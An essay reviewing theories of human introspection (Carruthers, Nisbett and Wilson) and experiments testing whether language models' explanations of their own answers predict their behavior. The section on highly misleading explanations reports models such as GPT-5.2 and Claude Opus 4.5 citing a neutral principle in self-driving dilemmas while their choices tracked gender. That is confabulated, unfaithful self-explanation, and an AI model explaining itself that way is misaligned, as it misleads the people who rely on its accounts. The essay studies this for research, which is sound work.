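If people use a single faculty to know their own minds and other people's, damage to it should impair both kinds of knowledge, and children should acquire both at about the same time. Children do begin to answer questions about their own and other people's false beliefs at about the same age, four. Nichols and Stich pointed to experiments in which children could say what they themselves knew before they could say what someone else knew. Carruthers answers that the question about the other person was harder, because the children could remember what they had seen but had to infer what the other person had seen.

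Carruthers and his colleagues tested the prediction on autistic people in two studies that Rimkevičius reviews. In the first, autistic people were worse than others at detecting lies. In the second, both autistic and non-autistic people who did well on mind-reading tasks also tended to do well at explicitly judging their own uncertainty. But some tasks only required people to act on their uncertainty, for instance by avoiding a question they were likely to get wrong. Autistic people did as well as others on these tasks, and performance was unrelated to mind-reading. Carruthers expected this because a person can be influenced by uncertainty without representing it as her own state of mind.

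The results support him, but a correlation between two abilities doesn't prove that they depend on one faculty. General verbal skill might help with both. Some autism researchers also think that people use one mechanism to understand themselves and others but can apply it more directly to themselves, and the correlation would fit that view equally well. Judging whether one's answer is right is also different from knowing what one has decided.

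In *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014), Uwe Peters challenges Carruthers' claim that people know even their conscious intentions by interpretation. His argument concerns a neurological patient whose hands both made inappropriate movements. The patient denied intending what the left hand did but reported intending what the right hand did. It is unclear why an intact mind-reading faculty would fail for the left hand, or why a damaged one would work for the right. Rimkevičius admits that the case is difficult but points out that a damaged introspective mechanism would not explain it any better.

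Great apes pose a different problem, because in some experiments they have behaved as though they understood that someone else had a false belief. Carruthers had argued that no nonhuman animal could understand this. Nobody has found that apes can attribute false beliefs to themselves. Rimkevičius suggests that mind-reading may have evolved for use on others and only later become available for use on oneself. This would preserve the theory's main idea, but it weakens the original prediction that any species with one ability also has the other.

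Carruthers also has an evolutionary argument. If people had evolved a special ability to monitor their own attitudes, its purpose would presumably have been to control them. But people mostly control their minds indirectly. They repeat a phone number to remember it, and they judge how well they have learned something by how easily it comes to mind. In studies by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people left alone with their thoughts generally found it unpleasant, and some gave themselves mild electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. However, self-monitoring could have been useful for other things, such as telling companions what one was about to do.

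### Thoughts without words or pictures

Carruthers' theory would be in doubt if people could report thoughts that came with no sensory cues. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected what look like such reports. He gives people a beeper that sounds at unpredictable times and asks them to describe what was in their minds just before it sounded. Some describe a definite thought that they had without words, images or other symbols. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking.

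Carruthers answers that the cues were probably there, but that people missed them because they were brief or forgot them because of the beep. He adds that some people never report such thoughts, others rarely do, and some take their reports back. People may also be able to infer the thought from their surroundings. If the beep sounds while a shopper is staring at an expensive box of cereal, she can infer that she was wondering whether to buy it, and so could anyone watching her.

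Rey thinks the theory should fail most clearly when a person has few outward cues to interpret, as in meditation. Someone lying still with her eyes closed often seems to know what she is thinking. This is the strongest intuitive case for what he calls modest introspectionism, the view that people know some of their attitudes directly but can still make many mistakes about them. Rimkevičius replies with a small pilot study, in which people resting in a brain scanner reported no fewer sensory experiences than usual, and a case study of an expert meditator whose experiences were unusually sensory. The people Rey describes may therefore have plenty of inner sensory experience to interpret, though both samples are far too small to settle the question.

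A deeper difficulty with such reports is that, if Carruthers is right, a report of a wordless thought is itself an interpretation, and so is a report that there were words. Psychologists reached a similar impasse a century ago, when they argued over whether thoughts without images existed and each side could appeal only to its own introspection (Jérôme Sackur, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2026). Carruthers' defense that someone overlooked a cue is reasonable for any particular report. But if he can always use it, no report collected in this way could count against him.

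Carruthers later looked to brain research for support, arguing in *The Centered Mind* (2015) that working memory, which holds the material people are consciously thinking about, depends on the senses. Brain scans show activity in sensory areas when people use working memory. But Wayne Wu has pointed out that this activity might be only one of the causes of remembering, while Carruthers' argument requires it to be part of the remembering itself.

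Morris suggests that people could notice more of their own thinking by attending to it. On Carruthers' view, attention can't make a decision conscious, because decisions are never in a form that the brain could broadcast. Attention could still help people notice images and words, which they may use in one of Morris's main examples, calling instances to mind. Morris would contradict Carruthers only if training allowed people to notice a decision that had no words or images attached.

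### Looking at the world instead

Byrne thinks that people can know their beliefs without either interpreting themselves or looking inward. If you want to know whether you believe that whales are mammals, you can simply consider whales. If you conclude that they are mammals, you can infer that you believe it:

1. Whales are mammals.
2. So, I believe that whales are mammals.

This looks like a terrible argument, because facts about whales are no evidence about anybody's beliefs. But anyone who reasons from the first line must already believe it, so the second line is true even if the first is false. Byrne's example is the false claim that Carruthers was born in Uganda. A person who reasons from that claim is still right that she believes it.

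Carruthers accepts something like this for perception, where a person goes from "There is a red tomato there" to "I am seeing a red tomato." He rejects it for belief and asks how the answer about whales is supposed to arrive. If it arrives as a sentence in inner speech, the person has to interpret the sentence. If it arrives silently, the mind-reading faculty has to detect that a judgment has occurred, which would be introspection.

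Byrne chooses the second option and denies that it requires any detecting. Someone who hears a kettle whistling can conclude that the water is boiling without first noticing that she believes the kettle is whistling, and she can reason from the fact about whales in the same way. This is a good answer, and it makes belief the weakest part of Carruthers' theory. But it helps much less with the reasons for an action. You may learn from considering whales that you believe they are mammals, but you won't learn whether a documentary or a schoolteacher convinced you.

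### Why beating an observer is not enough

In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves by the same method they use to interpret others. But he allows that a person also has her own inner speech and imagery to interpret, and with this better evidence she can know her own mind better than others do. In Byrne's terms, she can have privileged access to her decisions even though she learns of them by interpreting herself.

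Suppose that Ana, choosing between flats, silently says "too far" before turning one down. Later she interprets this inner speech and reports that she turned the flat down because of its location. Ben can't hear her inner speech, so she could explain her choice more accurately than he could without having introspected any decision. Remembering her old commute could give her the same advantage.

An observer baseline can therefore count against the idea that people explain themselves only with shared causal theories, since Ben has those theories too. The advantage over observers that Morris and colleagues found among people choosing homes and films is evidence against that idea. It isn't evidence against Carruthers' theory, which would also survive if the advantage disappeared. He warns that more evidence doesn't always make people more reliable. Ana's inner speech could mislead her, for example,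 if she said "too far" out of habit when the rent was what put her off.

To test Carruthers, an experimenter has to control the private cues. The accounts make different predictions about Ana and Ben:

| Situation | Only shared causal theories | Carruthers | Introspection of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben sees the flats and the choices | Ana has no advantage | Ana may have an advantage | Ana has an advantage |
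| Ben also learns what Ana said to herself and pictured | No advantage | Her advantage mostly disappears | Some advantage remains |
| Ana chooses while unable to talk to herself or picture things | No advantage | Her advantage mostly disappears | Her advantage remains |

The second situation is hard to arrange because Ana couldn't put all her images into words. If she thought aloud while Ben listened, any advantage she still had over him might come from the images she left out.

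The third is more practical. Psychologists can disrupt inner speech by having people repeat a word such as "the" aloud, and disrupt imagery by having them hold a pattern of dots in mind. An experimenter could have some people do both tasks while choosing flats and explaining each choice. Others would tap a difficult rhythm, which would distract them about as much but leave their inner speech and imagery largely intact. The experimenter would also have to check that both groups chose equally consistently, because nobody can accurately explain choices made at random.

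Carruthers' theory predicts that the first group's explanations would fall toward the observers' level and the second group's would not. If people can introspect their decisions, both groups should keep about the same advantage over the observers. No task suppresses inner speech and imagery completely, so a small remaining advantage in the first group would be weak evidence against the theory. Carruthers would find it much harder to explain if the first group kept its full advantage, provided the experimenter could rule out that people were relying on what they already knew about their own tastes.

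## Whether a model's own explanation predicts its behavior better than another model's

Nobody can look up the real reason for a language model's answer and compare it with the reason the model gives, so researchers check explanations indirectly. If an explanation is right about what drove an answer, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the model will do when the facts change.

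Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. A reader would expect it to approve the same application with a much higher income, and to reject it again if only the applicant's age changed. An experimenter can test both predictions by submitting the altered applications, which researchers call counterfactuals. An explanation has high counterfactual simulatability if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to counterfactuals. The reader, who may be a person or another model, is called the predictor, and the model being predicted is called the target model.

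### Predicting an answer from its explanation

Researchers used to score a model's explanations by how closely they resembled human-written ones. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, objected that this rewards a model for sounding human. If the correct answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation of why A is correct will score well, even though it can't explain why the model answered B.

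Hase and colleagues used a language model as an observer and had it predict the target's answer once from the question alone and once from the question and the explanation. They credited the explanation with the improvement. But many explanations give the answer away. For example, one question was what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard, and one option was exhaustion. The explanation was that someone who runs too hard is "likely to be exhausted." An observer can predict the answer from that without learning anything about how the model chose it. Even explanations written by people gave the answer away about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another. The researchers therefore calculated the average improvement separately for explanations that gave the answer away and those that didn't, then averaged the two.

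Counterfactuals mostly avoid this difficulty, because an explanation of one answer seldom contains the answer to a different question. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used them in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), where people predicted how a model would respond to edited inputs, but the explanations came from algorithms that analyze a model from outside. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to explanations that models write about themselves.

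### Pork in Casablanca

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Each statement is sensible, and anyone who read them would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly. But when Chen and colleagues asked, GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find in Casablanca.

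They repeated this on many questions, in four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same two models whose explanations are under test, write up to ten related questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. Readers decide what answer the explanation implies for each new question, and set aside any question for which it implies nothing.
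4. The target model answers the remaining questions.

An explanation's precision is the share of answers that match the readers' expectations. Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the new questions were, because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question is not very useful.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 percent. People who explained their own answers and then answered the related questions had a precision of 91.5 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for GPT-4 on the same examples. However, the people could remember what they had written and try to stay consistent with it, so they may not have known their own reasons any better.

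Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (.01), although different people's ratings correlated .39 with one another. Training a model to produce explanations that people approve of therefore may not make its explanations more informative about what it will do.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how often readers would have been right without the explanations, so a precision of 80 percent could mean that the explanations helped a great deal, made no difference or did harm. Someone who had never read GPT-4's explanation might also have guessed that the model would call pork belly hard to find in Casablanca. Hase and colleagues did measure accuracy without explanations, but they tested explanations only on the answers being explained. Neither group gave the predictor another model's explanation of the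 same answer, so neither could show whether it matters that the explanation comes from the model being predicted.

### The share of errors an explanation removes

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made both comparisons. Their predictors see a question, the target's answer and a counterfactual, and predict the target's answer to the counterfactual. They do this with and without the target's explanation. The normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

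NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent of the time with it, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. An explanation that raises accuracy from 90 to 93.3 percent also has an NSG of 0.33, because it too removes a third of the errors. The NSG is zero if the explanation makes no difference and negative if predictors do better without it.

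The score measures only the net change in correct predictions. If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80% over 100 predictions, it may have corrected ten errors, or corrected eighteen and caused eight new ones.

### How the choice of counterfactuals can spoil the test

The result depends heavily on which counterfactuals the experimenter chooses. If the counterfactuals are too different from the original question, predictors need to know things that the explanation does not mention. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen's paper, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one. Someone can follow this reasoning perfectly and still wrongly predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't give the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

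Other experimenters changed one detail at a time, which cannot show whether the model weighs two details differently when they occur together. This approach can also produce impossible cases, and a model's answers about those reveal little about how it treats real ones. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method on medical records, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

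Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations the same and varied the counterfactual follow-up questions. They had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to seven kinds of follow-up. Seeing the explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 76 to 82 percent when the follow-up added a relevant fact to the original question, but lowered it from 56 to 54 percent when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. Whether the explanations appeared to help could therefore depend on who wrote the questions.

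With the explanations, the volunteers' overall accuracy in predicting GPT-4's behavior rose from 61.4 percent to 63.4 percent. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

When Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, the gains were much larger, averaging about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions the volunteers also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. Gains measured with model predictors, including those described below, may therefore overstate how much people would learn from the same explanations.

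### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid bad counterfactuals by using real records. Six of their datasets describe actual or realistic cases, such as heart patients, employees who may leave their jobs and people contacted by a bank. For each case, they looked for others in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains template-generated dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an original question and a counterfactual, for a total of 7,000.

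They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. These included some of the strongest models available in January 2026, though developers have since released stronger ones. Five other models or members of the same families served as predictors. The predictors were told that the target was a human expert, such as an analyst in a personnel department, and that they should follow the expert's reasoning even if they disagreed with it.

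Every model's explanations made predictors more accurate. Predictors were right between 64 and 75 percent of the time without the explanations, depending on the target, and between 70 and 82 percent with them. NSG ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. Larger Qwen models wrote more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference among the commercial models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

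Explanations also helped weaker predictors more, raising the accuracy of the three weaker ones by 11 or 12 percentage points and that of the two stronger ones by about 5. The stronger predictors made fewer errors to begin with, but that explains only part of the difference, because the explanations removed about a third of the weaker predictors' errors and just under a quarter of the stronger ones'. Stronger predictors can apparently work out for themselves some of what weaker ones learn from the explanations.

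Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that a changed question would get a changed answer. When the target had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation, and 12 to 20 percent of the time with it. Any sensible explanation might have reduced this error, whether or not it described how the target had reached its answer.

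### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if many of them are bad. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the counterfactual wrong after reading it. Among the ten models whose rates they report, the rate ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model.

In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men in the car, and swerving, which would kill four women crossing on a red signal. It chose to stay on course and explained that a car should not actively steer into pedestrians. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. In both cases it spared the women, but its explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

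This looks very much like confabulation, with the models citing a respectable principle instead of what influenced them. But this does not show that models generally hide their social biases. In the income dataset, changes in race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to come with a misleading explanation. Misleading explanations were more common for education and occupation, perhaps because it is hard to say exactly how much they count.

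The rates of 6 to 15 percent may also overstate the harm. An explanation counts as highly misleading if every predictor is wrong after reading it, even if they would all have been wrong without it. Some of these explanations may therefore have been unhelpful without misleading anyone.

The car dilemmas had by far the lowest NSG, 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the questions about diabetes. For all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, explanations of these moral choices made the predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4 percent, so predictors made about 30 percent more errors after reading its explanations than before. People defend moral choices with many stock principles, and models are trained on a great deal of writing that uses them. A model can easily give a principle that fits one choice without applying it to the next.

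A less damning possibility is that some of these choices are arbitrary. In one dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked a case arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was honest but could not have helped a predictor foresee the next choice.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, which limits the score on any dataset. To estimate this limit, Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question many times and calculated the score of a perfect predictor, which always guesses the model's most common answer. Its NSG would be 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so their explanations achieved about 46 and 38 percent of the possible gain. Inconsistent answers therefore account for some of the shortfall, but not most of it.

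### Swapping in another model's explanation

None of these gains shows that a model has special knowledge of itself. An explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease may help the predictor because it describes what doctors look for, and another model could have written the same thing. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced the target's explanation with a cross-model explanation, written by a different model that had given the same answer.

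Mayne and colleagues took the three strongest models in each family. For each target and question, they found models from other families that had given the same answer, and showed the predictors those models' explanations instead of the target's. The predictors still predicted the target's answer to the counterfactual. The researchers left out predictors from the families involved so that no predictor would favor writing that resembled its own.

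| Target's family | NSG with the target's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage of own explanation (points) | Share of gain available from another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

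The last column is the second divided by the first. For GPT-5, for example, 31.7 / 35.9 is .88. (Some advantages differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

In every family, the target's own explanation was more useful than another model's, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But explanations from a model that had no information about the target except what the two had in common provided between 88 and 95 percent of the gain. The remaining advantage is very small. Predictors were wrong on roughly 28 questions in 100 without an explanation, so an advantage of 4.3 points of NSG means about one more correct prediction in 100, and Gemma's 1.7 points mean about one in 200.

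The two conditions did not always use the same predictors, which could matter for a difference this small, since the best predictor was right about seven percentage points more often than the worst. This is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the advantage still appeared when the target was a Gemini model, even though its own explanations went only to non-Gemini predictors, which excluded the most accurate of the five.

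A more serious limitation is that the outside model explained its own answers rather than the target's. Imagine that Ana and a stranger, Eva, both turn down the same flat. Someone who wants to predict what Ana will do about the next flat reads Eva's reasons for her own decision, believing they are Ana's. Eva's reasons are a weaker observer baseline than Ben's explanation, because Ben watched Ana choose and tried to work out her reasons. An outside model given many of the target's earlier answers, or trained on them, might close the remaining gap.

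Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a second swap test, using the reasoning that models write before answering. Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Reading Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

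The shared part was large because much of the reasoning was about the passage. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. A predictor who has read that remark will expect any careful model to answer that the passage doesn't give a date. This is a new form of the problem that worried Hase and colleagues, since an explanation of one answer can reveal the next when both concern the same text.

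### What the remaining advantage could be

Most of the models that Mayne and colleagues tested write out some reasoning before they answer, and the predictors did not see this reasoning. A model can use it when explaining itself, but an outside model can't. This would be privileged access without introspection, because anyone who read the reasoning could use it too. Ana has similar access when she remembers saying "too far" to herself before turning down a flat.

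The Gemma models were the only ones that do not write such reasoning, yet their own explanations still had an advantage. Access to a reasoning trace therefore can't fully explain the advantage, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of an introspection effect. However, Gemma's advantage was the smallest of the five, and it shrank to 0.8 points when they included the smallest Gemma model.

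They also switched off reasoning in two models that normally use it, and swapped the models' explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage was then 3.4 points, compared with 4.9 to 6.5 when it reasoned first. GPT-5.2's was 8.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 to 6.6 with it, though the 8.9 figure is quite uncertain. These results are better evidence than the Gemma result that something besides the reasoning trace contributes to the advantage.

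Even so, a model without a separate reasoning trace may have reasoned in its explanation. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation came first, it could help cause the answer, so it didn't have to report an earlier process. If the model tends to write similar things about similar cases, its explanation will help predict its later answers without any introspection. Comparing only cases where the answer came first would remove this possibility.

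The models also differ in what they believe about the world. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had been there less than three years, while Sonnet emphasized that she was in her thirties with a degree but still had an entry-level position and a low salary. In the counterfactual, she had been there three to five years and had a postgraduate education. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when they read the other model's.

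Self-explanation did strikingly well here, but the result may show only that the two models have different theories about why people leave jobs. GPT-5.2 could state its theory and apply it to the next employee without observing how it had reached its answer about this one. The control that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for the stockbroker would work here too. Before showing each model any records, an experimenter could ask it what generally makes employees leave, then give the predictors that statement instead of the explanation. If they predicted just as well, the explanation would contain no special information about how the model had reached the particular answer.

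An explanation may also show how close the model came to giving the other answer. "The risk is real, but on balance she will stay" suggests that a small change in the case could change the answer, while a confident explanation suggests that it couldn't. Another model's explanation shows only that other model's doubts. A model might accurately express how doubtful it is while being wrong about its reasons, just as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects knew how much they liked the job applicant but not why. Mayne and colleagues found that the commercial models' explanations generally helped more when the models reported high confidence, though this does not show that the wording of the explanations conveyed that confidence.

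In a LessWrong summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that models learned facts about themselves during training. A model trained on long tasks may have learned something about its own habits because this helped it plan. It could then recall that it tends to weigh job tenure heavily, much as a person can remember that they hate commuting.

The advantage is therefore evidence that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model, but it is weak evidence of introspection. Different models, unlike Nisbett and Wilson's subjects and observers, may have different general theories, and such differences in belief would produce an advantage even if every model explained itself entirely from its theories.

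### Asking a model to change its own answer

In all these experiments, someone other than the target chose the counterfactuals. In an earlier paper, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and another group of colleagues had models write their own. They gave a model a case it had already judged and asked it to edit the case so that its judgment would change. This tests directly, without a predictor, whether the model can foresee its own behavior.

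The models usually changed their answers, but with much larger edits than necessary. When told to make the smallest edit that would work, they tended to make edits too small to change the answer. Their edits seemed to go in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Choosing the direction takes little self-knowledge, since almost anyone could guess that a model will rate heart disease as more likely in an older patient with worse test results. The right amount depends on the point at which this particular model's answer changes, so choosing it requires information about that model.

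Hong and Roth's volunteers read GPT-4's explanations and were still often wrong about what it would do next. The explanations, the questions or the volunteers could have been at fault. Mayne's models, by contrast, had to predict only their own behavior and could choose the question, so a careless reader or an unsuitable question from someone else can't explain their errors.

### Behavior that surprised the experimenters

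The questions that Mayne and colleagues asked in 2026 partly resemble the choices between homes that Morris and colleagues studied in people. Each question spelled out the features that could matter, and the researchers told the model to list the most important ones, so nobody had to discover an unexpected influence.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected influences on models' behavior. They collected models' responses to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had another model pick out responses that seemed odd. An AI agent then edited each prompt to find out what made the odd behavior more or less common.

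In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a random-number function. It gave the function's range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min." When the agent renamed them "a" and "b," which does not change what the program does, the mistake occurred in only one of 30 attempts. The model had apparently inferred a range from the original names instead of working through the arithmetic.

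Karvonen and colleagues then asked predictors to judge whether a particular edit would change the behavior. To make this difficult, they included edits that the agent had considered promising but turned out to have little effect. They also trained models on the agent's explanations of the models' odd behavior, to teach them to explain such behavior themselves. The trained models' explanations of new cases helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often false.

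Karvonen and colleagues deliberately selected behavior that seemed odd, and Nisbett and Wilson would have expected such behavior to be hard to explain. A model can explain a prediction about heart disease by mentioning chest pain, which is a likely influence, but it would seldom learn from human writing to attribute an arithmetic mistake to the name of a variable. Karvonen and colleagues' result therefore does not show that explanations are equally misleading for ordinary answers, whose causes are more often the ones people would guess.

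## Outside models given the same evidence about the target

In the swap test that Mayne and colleagues ran, the outside model had no record of how the target behaved. The cross-training test is fairer because it gives the outside model such records. Researchers fine-tune both the target and a different model, called the cross-trained model, on the same records of the target's behavior. Both then predict what the target will do in new cases. If the target still predicts itself better, it seems to be using something that isn't in the records.

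### The second letter of an answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced this test in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a short task, such as continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji." In a separate conversation, they described the task and asked what the second character of the model's answer would be. A model that would continue with "Togo" should reply "o." They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could simply do the task. They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

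Binder and colleagues trained the models on 30,000 examples and tested them on kinds of task that were not in the training set.

| Target | Accuracy before training | After training on its own behavior | Outside model trained on the target's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 0.8 points below the target |

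Since GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other could, the result can't be due to one being the better predictor. More examples would probably not have helped the outside model much, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples.

The self-trained models were also better at estimating how likely their various answers were, even though the training examples gave only the most likely answer to each question. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should estimate a 70 percent chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". In one set of tasks, Llama's average error in such estimates fell from 23.0 before training to 8.7 after training on itself. The cross-trained model's average error was 21.3.

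Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its answers would change. On new questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorized facts about its earlier behavior should have predicted the old answer more often.

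### Working out the answer silently

A person asked for the second letter of the first animal that comes to mind can think of an animal and spell it without knowing anything about how her mind chooses animals. Binder and colleagues suspect that their models did something similar. When asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount," a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u."

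Such self-simulation would explain why GPT-4o predicted Llama poorly, since GPT-4o can work out its own answer but cannot run Llama. It would also explain the better estimates and the adjustment to new behavior, because a model that works out its answer afresh uses its current tendencies.

Because self-simulation doesn't require a model to monitor its own processes, *Can LLMs Introspect?* doesn't count it as introspection in the strong sense. A model also relies on its internal states when it judges whether a film review is favorable, but nobody calls that introspection. A model can also learn only what it would answer from self-simulation, not why.

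The models' failures fit this explanation. They did poorly at predicting features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write. A model makes one pass through its network for each piece of text, and it might work out a single word in one pass but hardly a whole story. *Looking Inward* (2024), the earlier version of the paper, also reports that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's follow-up question would influence them, a task closer to asking a model for the reason behind its answer.

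### No model is more like the target than itself

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data and may generalize differently from the same examples. When the records don't cover a case, each model may rely on its own tendencies. These will mislead the outside model but will usually help the target predict itself, so the target could predict more accurately without introspecting or even working out its answer in advance.

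If this is right, an outside model should do better the more it resembles the target, and a near-twin should do about as well as the target. Song and colleagues tested this on 21 openly available models, using sentence pairs like "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks." They calculated the probability each model assigned to each sentence, which they could do without asking the model anything. They then asked each model which sentence was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities from every model, including its own. Some of the models were versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

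A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical models. They matched the probabilities of unrelated models slightly less well, as one would expect from similarity alone. When Song and colleagues adjusted statistically for similarity, they found no extra advantage for a model paired with itself. The result was the same when models chose the next word in Wikipedia passages, news passages, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

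However, the correlations between answers and probabilities were never above .25, even within one model, so any advantage a model had in reporting its own probabilities would have been hard to detect. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood them. They may have relied on what they had read about grammar instead of on their own tendencies as writers. Song and colleagues also did no fine-tuning, and Binder's models predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning too. The study therefore shows that these models don't readily report their own probabilities, but not that similarity caused Binder's result.

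To find out, an experimenter would have to repeat the cross-training test with a near-twin of the target as the outside model. The twin can't be an exact copy, because a copy could predict the target by predicting itself. If the two models gave the same answer to 95 of 100 questions, only the other five could show whether the target had information that its twin lacked. The experimenter would need many questions on which they disagree.

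### Preferences drawn at random

A model might also predict itself well because it both makes and explains choices as most people would. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by giving models preferences that no one could guess from knowing how people typically choose. The experiment resembles the one in which Morris and colleagues had people choose between homes, and Morris worked on both.

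Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters who each chose between options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. They drew five attribute weights for each character at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They calculated which option each character would pick in 50 choices and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the resulting 5,000 choices. The weights never appeared in the training data.

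The researchers then had each model make 5,000 new choices in character and estimated the weights it was using. These estimates correlated .84 and .87 with the weights the researchers had drawn, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports correlated .54 and .50 with the estimated weights, while reports from the same models without the training were close to useless.

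Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report correctly on half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. Accuracy also improved for preferences the models had before any of this training, so they had not merely learned to recite the random weights.

This is good evidence that a model can describe a pattern in its choices that nobody has described to it. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because the comparison models had never seen the choices. If Claude had trained on the same 5,000 examples, it might have learned just as well that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. An outsider could even estimate the weights from those examples with ordinary statistics.

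To test whether the models were only recalling a fact about Macbeth stored during training, an experimenter could later change how a model chooses for Macbeth without mentioning any weights. The model's reports would then change only if they depended on its current process rather than on the stored fact.

### Learning to explain oneself and others

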